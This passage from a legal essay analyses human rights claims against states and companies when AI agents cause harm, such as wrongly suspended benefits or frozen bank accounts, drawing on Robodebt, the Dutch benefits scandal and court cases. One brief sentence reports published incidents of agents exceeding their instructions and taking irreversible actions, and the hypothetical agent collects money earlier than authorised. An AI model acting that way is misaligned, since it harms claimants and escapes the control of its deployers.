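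States of mind matter more often in American constitutional law. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the stairs, and the Supreme Court held that mere carelessness does not "deprive" anyone of liberty or property. An American welfare office might argue that its agent's mistake was careless at worst. That argument should fail in Ms A's basic case, because the office meant to take her money and was wrong only about whether it was entitled to. The argument is slightly stronger if the agent collected after three days, because nobody meant to take the money so soon.

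The most important of these rules for automated decisions concerns race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, challenged a verbal test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the test, holding that a neutral rule does not violate the Constitution merely because it harms one race more. Claimants must also show a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court added that knowing about the effect is not enough. The state must have chosen the rule "because of" the harm to the group, not merely "in spite of" it. Claimants can prove purpose indirectly, for example from the history of a decision or a sudden departure from normal procedure.

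The Strasbourg Court requires much less. In *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007), 18 Roma children from Ostrava complained that the authorities had placed them in special schools for children with learning difficulties after psychological tests. By their figures, a Roma child there was 27 times as likely as other children to be placed in one. The Court held that a neutral policy can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a group, and that applicants need not prove intention. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, as opposed to direct discrimination, which is treating somebody worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity. Once reliable statistics show a disproportionate effect, the state must justify it on grounds unrelated to ethnicity. The Czech government could not, partly because there was at least a danger that the tests were biased.

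### How far the responsibility gap reaches

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, credit the idea of a responsibility gap to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot always predict what the machines will do. In outline:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she intended it or could have foreseen it.
2. An AI agent that works out its own steps can cause a harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen.
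3. The agent is not to blame either, because it has no guilty mind.
4. Nobody is therefore to blame for some of the harms that AI agents cause.

Most rights can be violated even when nobody is to blame, so finding nobody to blame does not by itself show that the state has violated no right.

| Right | What the claimant must show | Does the gap matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Property and private life (European Convention) | An interference that the state cannot justify | No |
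| Fair hearing (European Convention) | An unfair procedure | No |
| Freedom from inhuman or degrading treatment (European Convention) | Sufficiently severe treatment; a bad purpose counts but is not essential | Rarely |
| Freedom from discrimination (European Convention) | An unjustified difference in treatment or in effect | No |
| Freedom from torture (UN convention) | Intention and a purpose | Yes |
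| Equal protection on grounds of race (US Constitution) | An explicit racial classification or a discriminatory purpose | Yes, unless the classification is explicit |

Article 18 of the European Convention belongs with the last two rows. It forbids states from restricting rights for a hidden purpose, for example by jailing an opposition politician on a pretext, so a claimant has to show the authorities' actual purpose.

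The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent reading bank statements would mistake some family support for wages, even though nobody at the office could have foreseen that it would misread payments from Ms A's brother. Courts that apply a foreseeability test usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact details. This narrows the gap where carelessness is enough for liability, but it doesn't help a claimant who has to prove purpose, because an official can foresee a harm without wanting it.

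In practice, someone is sometimes blamed despite the gap. Mukherjee and Chang describe a fatal 2018 collision involving an Uber test car that was driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The safety driver's nearest equivalent in the welfare office would be the official who reads the weekly total, who had less control over the agent than the people who set it up.

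### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters and demanded the money back. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A statistical model helped choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored each application and passed the riskiest to an official, who received no explanation of the score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

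The model made the office more likely to examine a foreign parent's file, but the ruinous debts came from a separate rule. Under that rule, which the courts upheld until 2019, a parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a small error.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated the tax office's use of nationality data. It found the processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax office should have deleted these records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, a count of everyone on record rather than of the parents harmed. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the office used the data to assess applications, fight organised fraud and automatically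 classify applications by risk, but did not need it for any of these purposes. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million for breaching the GDPR's rules on lawful processing. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called the case an example of how unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination. In April 2022 the AP added a €3.7 million fine for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled, according to its *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

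The number of parents affected is harder to establish. The state has compensated tens of thousands, but some may not have been victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 people as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, and the ministry will not ask for it back. Meanwhile, the state's liability may be growing. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask the government about a ruling published on 25 November that holds the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children.

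The authority asked whether the office needed the data, so it did not have to find that anyone disliked foreigners. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a GDPR fine does require some fault, but negligence is enough and the organisation's managers need not have known of the breach. Under the European Convention, a difference in treatment based only on nationality requires "very weighty reasons". Austria failed that test in *Gaygusuz* (1996) after refusing emergency benefits to a Turkish worker. Parents could also rely on the effects of the tax office's checks. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the office had selected parents of foreign origin disproportionately often, which raised a presumption of discrimination that the office would have to rebut.

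The nationality factor would have been vulnerable even under American law, because somebody chose to include it. The Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Richardson* (1971) that state welfare rules treating non-citizens worse must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The parents would have had a much weaker American case if the model had never received their nationality and worked from their names and postcodes.

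### The chatbot and the humanities grants

An American court has ruled on whether a government can blame a chatbot for a discriminatory classification. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grantees sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

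The endowment's staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) when two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, drew up the final lists. One of the two, Justin Fox, took the grants rated as unconnected and put each short description into ChatGPT. He asked whether it related "at all to DEI", and asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a museum pavilion with a whale skeleton, an edition of ancient Roman laws and a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

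In all, 1,057 grants ended because the review process had linked them to DEI. The endowment's acting chairman did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but DOGE refused and sent the termination letters in his name.

The government argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon rejected this argument, holding that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with the reason ChatGPT gave. The judge concluded that the government and ChatGPT were not distinct actors for constitutional purposes, and that the cancellations violated freedom of speech.

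She also found that the government had discriminated by race, religion and sex, among other characteristics. *Washington v. Davis* did not bar this finding, because officials who sort explicitly by race face strict scrutiny whatever their motives. The evidence included Fox's searches of the descriptions for words such as "Tribal" and "Gay". When a lawyer asked him why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race".

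Part of McMahon's reasoning could make an office responsible for an explicit racial classification that no official wrote. She noted that Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid relying on protected characteristics, and she treated the racial reasons it then produced as the government's own classifications. But here officials had adopted the answers and Fox had defended several under oath, so the ruling gives less support to a claim about an agent whose output nobody read. DOGE had also sorted projects by subject, not people by race, and an appeal court may treat that differently. The government appealed on 6 July, and the litigation was continuing in late August, according to Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

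### Looking for intention in the people behind an agent

When no official testifies as frankly as Fox did, a claimant has to infer a state of mind from what people did. If an office gives its agent claimants' countries of birth, or tells it to concentrate on districts where one minority lives, a court can examine that design choice like any other policy. But few offices would put such a choice in writing. Much of an agent's behaviour also comes from a model trained by an outside company, whose staff may never have thought about welfare claimants.

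The intention could also lie in the decision to deploy the agent. An office might adopt an agent despite test results showing that it misreads the finances of some communities. That would prove the office knew of a risk, which is enough for negligence, but under *Feeney* the office could answer that it adopted the agent in spite of the effect on those communities rather than because of it.

Continued use after known errors is better evidence of intention. Suppose the office's own monthly audits keep showing that the agent wrongly suspends one group's benefits, and managers leave it running because recoveries are up. Each month they choose to continue knowing the results, and an American court could count that towards a finding of purpose. It might still not be enough, since managers who want the money may not care who loses it, and indifference to a group is different from wanting to harm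 it. An office could also avoid creating this evidence by never auditing the agent, unless courts treat a deliberate refusal to look as knowledge.

For torture, the word "acquiescence" in Article 1 seems to strengthen the case against officials who keep using the software, because it covers an official who knows about the suffering and lets it go on. But acquiescence establishes only the official's involvement. The definition still requires somebody to inflict the suffering intentionally, and in the prison example the only candidate apart from the officials is software. A court would therefore have to find the intention in the officials' decision to leave the detainee where he was. The Committee's objective approach makes that easier.

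Mukherjee and Chang propose using the system's own behaviour as evidence, an idea they call "operational agency". After a harm, a court would treat how the system pursued goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicted consequences as a proxy for foresight, and what safeguards it had as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then map the causal links between the developer, the deployer and the user to divide culpability among them. The proposal would not make AI systems legal persons or credit them with minds. It is modelled partly on the criminal law's doctrine of the innocent agent, under which somebody who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty of that crime.

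The part about safeguards is convincing. The office chose whether its payment system would block early withdrawals, so a missing block is good evidence of carelessness, and a working one would help a careful office defend itself. The inference from an agent's apparent goal to a human's intention is much weaker. An agent told to find undeclared income may rely on surnames because its model learned an association from its training data, and even if it does so consistently, that is little evidence of what officials wanted. If a court presumed intention anyway, it would in practice be imposing liability for effects. The court in *D.H.* did so openly, but an American trial court cannot, because *Washington v. Davis* binds it. The proposal would work better as a rule requiring the office to explain its agent's behaviour, since the office holds the logs and can run the tests.

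### Ms A and her brother's surname

Suppose Ms A and her brother belong to an ethnic minority whose families often support relatives in other households. Nobody told the agent to consider ethnicity, and her file does not record it. But the names on the transfers indicate it, and the agent is more likely to label a regular payment as wages when the sender's surname is common in that minority.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 claimants who receive regular gifts from relatives and have no undeclared earnings, 1,000 belong to the minority. If the agent suspends 200 of those 1,000 and 90 of the other 9,000, the suspension rates are 20% and 1%. The office could not attribute the difference to the minority hiding more wages, because nobody in the group hid any. Under *D.H.*, that should be enough to require the state to justify the difference, and it is hard to see how it could, since the suspensions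 were mistakes.

Ms A might also argue that using the surname is direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had fixed its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, citing tampering. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination, which does not depend on motive. It is unsettled whether an agent's reliance on a surname is a "reason" in that sense, but Ms A can still win on indirect discrimination. The woman who complained in *CHEZ* was not Roma, so a claimant who had married into the surname could bring the same claim.

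In practice, Ms A would have difficulty getting the figures. An office that does not record ethnicity cannot produce the two rates, and one that records it may be unwilling to produce them. In Britain, the duty to check for bias, which the police breached in *Bridges*, would require the office to compare the rates. Elsewhere, Ms A could ask the court to order the office to rerun a sample of files with only the surnames changed.

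An American claimant would need that test even more. Some federal statutes on jobs and housing cover discriminatory effects, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) individuals have been unable to sue over such effects in federally funded programmes under the main civil rights statute for those programmes, so she would have to rely on the Constitution. If the agent's log gave the surname as a reason, she could use McMahon's approach and argue that the office had classified her explicitly by ethnicity. If the log mentioned only the regular payment dates, the office would rely on *Washington v. Davis*. Because a model's written reasons are often incomplete, two claimants whom the agent treated identically could get different results in court. Evidence that the suspension disappears when only the surname changes would help to reduce that difference. No court appears to have decided whether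 a criterion that no official chose, and that only testing reveals, is an explicit classification.

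## Private agents and the state's duty to protect people from them

Now suppose Ms A's bank, rather than the welfare office, causes the harm. The bank runs its own AI agent to look for suspicious accounts. The agent takes the 14 transfers for the proceeds of an undeclared business and freezes her account. As in the original case, Ms A can't pay her rent, but her human rights claim is much weaker.

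The treaties do not bind the bank, and the freeze is not an act of the state under the ILC Articles, since the bank used its own contractual powers and no official directed it. The software makes no difference, because a freeze by a bank clerk would not be the state's act either. Other laws do bind the bank, including the data protection law under which the Dutch authority fined Uber. But under human rights law, Ms A would have to claim that the state failed to protect her from the bank.

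### When a contractor uses the state's powers

Ms A is better placed if a contractor runs the welfare office's agent with its own staff and servers. In *Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom* (1993), a private school's headmaster had beaten a seven-year-old boy with a gym shoe. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state remains responsible for its obligations when it delegates them to private bodies. The boy lost because the Court did not think the punishment was severe enough to violate his rights, but the principle would help Ms A before the same court. Whether she could also sue the contractor for violating her rights depends on national law.

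Under the United Kingdom's Human Rights Act 1998, people can sue a "public authority", which includes a private body if some of its functions are "of a public nature". The Act does not cover such a body's private acts. A security company can be a public authority when it runs a prison under contract, but not when it guards an office block.

The leading case is *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007). The council had placed an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a private care home, largely at public expense, and the company that ran the home wanted her to leave. The House of Lords held by three to two that the company was not performing a public function. The majority regarded the company as an ordinary business that made a profit under private contracts and had no special legal powers over its residents. The dissenting judges gave more weight to the state's decision to take responsibility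 for the woman's care. Parliament reversed the result for care homes the following year but did not change the general test.

Ms A should pass even the majority's test. No ordinary business can suspend a state benefit or withdraw money from a stranger's bank account, so the contractor could do these things only by using the office's legal powers. If its agent only wrote letters and telephoned claimants, as any debt collector might, *YL* would make her claim much harder. A company that only supplied the model would almost certainly fall outside the Act. The collection after three days is probably still a public act, because the agent used the office's powers to take the money. The contractor might argue, though, that the office had never authorised that collection.

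### What the state should have known

Ms A has to rely on positive obligations against the bank. The Strasbourg Court's best-known statement of them is in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He changed his surname to Osman, and the police heard about graffiti and about attacks on the family's home. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed the boy's father.

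The Court held that a state violates the right to life if the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. It rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, but warned against imposing an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. The family lost on this point because, on the evidence, the police never had enough reason to think that lives were in danger.

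*K.U. v Finland* (2008) concerns the state's laws rather than the conduct of its police. In 1999 somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with his age, a description and a link to his photograph and telephone number. A man wrote to the boy proposing to meet. The police asked the internet provider to identify the person who had placed the advertisement. The provider refused, citing its duty of confidentiality, and the Finnish courts found they had no power to order disclosure for that type of offence.

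The Court found that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. The newness of the internet did not excuse the gap in Finnish law, because it was already well known that criminals could exploit online anonymity. A claim for damages against the provider was not enough, since the boy needed the authorities to be able to find the person responsible. Finland later changed its law, but too late to help him.

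*K.U.* applies most directly to untraceable agents. Suppose a fraudster's agent writes to Ms A in the welfare office's name and collects a "debt" from her. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the technical standards agents use to identify themselves can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering each AI system against an identified legal person. *K.U.* does not require a register, because the Court generally leaves the choice of means to states, and the facts of that case, an advertisement that exposed a child to abuse, were much graver than the theft of 5,600 euros. But it does support the narrower conclusion that police need a legal power to find out who runs an agent that has done serious harm.

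### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

A government might defend itself by arguing that:

1. a state fails in its duty to protect only if it knew or ought to have known of the risk;
2. nobody can predict what a particular AI agent will do;
3. the state therefore could not have known.

This is a good defence when the claimant relies on *Osman*. No regulator could have known that this bank's agent would misread the transfers from Ms A's brother. Most victims of an erratic agent will be in the same position, because nobody could have identified them in advance and the risk to them was not immediate until the agent acted. The answer changes if a regulator receives 50 complaints about the same agent and does nothing before the 51st customer loses access to her money, though *Osman* concerned a threat to life.

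A state's defence that it could not have foreseen the harm is much weaker when the claimant argues that the law itself was inadequate. That claim requires only knowledge that agents do this kind of thing, not a prediction of what one agent will do to one person. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below. Nobody could have predicted the day, but an expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier, and the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. A state may therefore have to protect people from dangers that have no legal personality, including AI agents.

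Blycha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the people who deploy agents. They argue that deployers ought to know agents can cause this kind of harm, because published incidents describe agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so deployers cannot cite it to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They rely partly on *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy won damages for burns from a paraffin lamp although nobody could have foreseen that it would explode.

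Their argument comes from negligence law, where foreseeability is easier to show than before the Strasbourg Court. Under one of the Australian cases they cite, any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" is foreseeable, while *Osman* requires a real and immediate risk. The argument also concerns the bank, which chose to run the agent, whereas the state only allowed it to. It therefore cannot prove that the state committed a violation, but it does make it hard for a government to claim that the danger was unknown.

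Lawsuits may soon make it even harder for governments to claim they did not know the risks of AI agents. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations are unproven, but having made them in court, California could hardly claim later that it did not know agents might cause such harm.

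A state's knowledge of a danger doesn't settle how much it must do about it. The duty is light in a dispute over money between two private parties. In *Kotov v Russia* (2012), a man lost most of his savings after the liquidator of a failed bank paid other creditors first. The Strasbourg Court held that the liquidator was not acting for the state and that Russia had done enough, because its law had let the man claim damages from the liquidator. By that standard, the state would probably owe Ms A a court that could examine why the bank froze her account and order it to compensate her for a mistake. She would have a serious case against the state if the law let banks freeze accounts without giving reasons and barred the courts from asking for them.

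### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would spell out more of what states must do. Article 2, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". Because the definition also says that systems vary in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", a government could not argue that an agent was too autonomous for the treaty to cover.

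Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which covers the welfare office and its contractor. For other private actors, such as Ms A's bank, a party must address the risks, but EU Monitor explains that it may do so by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

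Parties to the convention have already chosen differently. According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), Norway has declared that it will apply the main chapters to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the same chapters to private actors through its AI Act and other EU law. The EU's approach may not help Ms A much, even after the Act's postponed rules take effect in December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the strictest requirements probably would not apply to her bank's agent.

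The treaty also lets a party exempt activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. It does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. An agent that a security service uses to pick out suspects could therefore fall outside the treaty, even though the European Convention would still apply to it.

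Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. When a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that it is documented and that affected people can get enough information to contest decisions made or "substantially informed" by it. This wording is broader than that of Article 22 of the GDPR because it covers decisions that an official made after relying on the software. Affected people must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose rights a system significantly affects, and says that states should seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

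None of this binds anyone as treaty law yet. In late October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. Even in force, the treaty would have no court to hear complaints. It could still influence the Strasbourg Court, which held in *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008) that it may interpret the European Convention in light of treaties that the state concerned has not ratified.

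### The international gap and the domestic reply

The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, companies should investigate how their business affects human rights, prevent or reduce harm, and help put it right. States should supervise the companies they hire to provide public services. The Principles apply to all companies but are not legally binding.

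According to a Just Security post, international accountability for the harm AI agents cause is "not a given", partly because companies' human rights commitments are voluntary. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national laws among the gaps. The post presents the Partnership's work, so the two sources are not independent.

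The gap is real, but international law was never the main way to hold a bank or an airline to account. Just Security partly accepts this, saying that enforcement depends on states and their domestic legal systems. A state largely meets its duty to protect by giving people laws they can use against companies, so a gap in the treaties need not leave Ms A without protection. This argument is weaker across borders. If the agent that defrauded her ran on servers abroad for a company nobody could find, a good national statute would achieve little without another government's help.

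### Courts that look through the software

Domestic law can fill the gap only if someone is legally responsible for what an agent does. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls AI agents "de facto subjects of law", because their behaviour can comply with the law or break it whatever their legal status. That describes the problem well, but it doesn't give Ms A anyone to sue, since an agent owns nothing and cannot pay damages.

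So far, courts have looked for the person or company behind the system. Solicitors Journal finds this pattern in several common law cases, though it finds no decision directly about an agent that plans and acts for itself. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs made contracts at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer had known when writing the program. That approach suits programs that follow fixed rules, but no programmer decided how Ms A's bank should interpret her brother's transfers.

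The clearest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, but the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

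Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

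Moffatt succeeded against an airline, but Joseph Pintarich failed against the Australian Taxation Office, which successfully disowned part of a computer-generated letter. Their claims differed, since Moffatt wanted compensation for careless information and Pintarich needed the letter to count as a decision. Still, it is odd that a customer could rely on an airline's chatbot when a taxpayer could not rely on an official letter. *Moffatt* is a limited precedent because it does not bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information. The tribunal also required negligence, which it found without examining how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. A bank that produced good test results might have a better defence.

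*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley says that software from Workday, which many employers use to screen applicants, repeatedly rejected him because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, allowed his claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the old legal sense of someone to whom they had delegated part of their job. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, she noted his allegation that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

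On this reasoning, greater autonomy makes the supplier more likely to be liable, the opposite of what the responsibility gap would suggest. Lin also refused to draw an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers", as quoted by Epstein Becker Green. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* recounts her example of an employer whose software automatically screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If the supplier had designed it to do so without the employer's knowledge, a law that applied only to employers would not cover the discrimination.

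But the court has not ruled on whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. The two sides dispute whether the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants from apparently neutral practices that hit older people harder. HR Dive reports that Workday cited two federal appeals courts that say it does not. According to Duane Morris, a June 2026 decision on another motion to dismiss was not a final ruling on the merits either.

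On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

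Workday may be right that its software never scored many of these people, but an applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether a person, a program or nobody read the application. A right to sue does little for people who cannot find out whether they have a claim. The problem in *K.U.* was similar, though the harm there was far worse.

### What the new product liability rules leave out

The EU has gone further by removing the need to prove fault in some cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. A manufacturer is liable if a defective product causes damage, even if it was careful. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release, so a developer cannot rely only on the agent having behaved well when it was sold.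 The developer may still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes that defence.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. Those are the main harms in Ms A's case and the ones at issue in the Dutch benefits scandal and *Mobley*. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

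The Directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a bank that bought a sound agent and gave it too much power over customers' accounts would usually not be liable under it. If the agent was defective and the freeze caused Ms A a medically diagnosable illness, she could claim for the illness from the developer, but she would need another law to recover the rent she could not pay.

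## Remedies when no official is at fault

Suppose a tribunal accepts that the money from Ms A's brother was a gift. By then she has lived for months without her benefit, her landlord has begun to evict her, and other public bodies have wrongly recorded that she hid wages. What the state still owes her depends on the right to an effective remedy, which Article 13 of the European Convention and Article 2(3) of the ICCPR guarantee.

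Article 13 covers anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated a Convention right, so Ms A does not have to prove the violation first. The body that hears her need not be a court, and several procedures can together provide an effective remedy even if none would be enough alone. But they must deal with the substance of her complaint and be able to give her appropriate relief, in practice as well as in law. The ICCPR also requires the authorities to enforce any remedy she is granted.

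### What an agent makes harder

A complete remedy has five parts. The victim finds out what happened, and the state stops it, gives back what it took, compensates her for any other harm and prevents it from happening again.

Ms A found out because her account was empty. Most people whose bank records the agent read will never know, because it took no action against them. An agent could read a whole town's accounts in a week, far more than a clerk could. In cases about secret surveillance, the Strasbourg Court has linked effective remedies to whether the authorities tell people afterwards, since people cannot complain about a search they don't know about. The same reasoning should cover an agent's searches, though the Court has not yet applied it to them.

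A violation is harder to stop when it happens quickly. In *De Souza Ribeiro v France* (2012), the authorities deported a man from French Guiana less than an hour after he asked a court to prevent it, and the Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 13 because no judge had been able to examine his case in time. An agent can suspend a benefit and empty an account in seconds. It may also repeat the violation. If the tribunal rules for Ms A in March and nobody changes the agent's instructions, the agent will find the same deposits in April and may reach the same conclusion. To comply with the ruling, the office has to block further action on her file in the payment system.

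Repaying the 5,600 euros is simple, but the agent may have passed its finding to the tax office or the housing department, or kept a note of it for later cases. The office that used the agent has to trace every copy, which it can do only if it recorded where the agent sent or stored the finding.

The lack of a culprit matters most for compensation, because national law often makes damages depend on fault. Australian agencies can make discretionary payments when they have no legal liability, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) criticised how they do it. Ms A would be better off in the EU, where Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim damages for unlawful data processing, including for distress. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the law presumes the organisation's fault, so the office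 would have to prove that it was not responsible. Ms A would still have to prove her harm, which an eviction notice would help her do.

Preventing a repeat of an error used to mean retraining a clerk or correcting a line of code. No line of code made the agent treat a brother as an employer, and a new instruction may not work in every case, so the office would have to test the agent again on old files. Unlike an office full of clerks, the office can also search every past case for regular transfers from relatives and reopen all the matching cases at once.

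### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how hard it can be to obtain a remedy, even when the error is a single rule that anyone can understand. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until late 2019, with a pause in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved, explains the method. The software took a person's annual employment income from tax records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights. If a fortnight's share was higher than the income the person had reported to the benefits agency for that fortnight, the system inferred that she had under-reported her earnings.

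Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she lives on benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$13,000, so the software treats her as having earned A$500 every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

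The agency then invited her to prove the inference wrong, and if she could not, it demanded the money. This reversed the burden of proof, because an agency claiming a debt would normally have to prove it. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, further back than the tax office told people to keep records. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, whereas the government expected the new system to send 20,000 notices a week.

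In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million.

### Why appeals did not end it

People who appealed often won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed against the rulings nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only one person and later claimants had no way of learning about it.

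The agency could also end a test case by reducing the debt. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of about A$4,000 in the Federal Court, and the agency recalculated it as zero. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency had seized. The agency recalculated her debt of more than A$2,700 as A$1.48, but the case continued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law, and in November the government agreed to court orders declaring the demand to Amato invalid.

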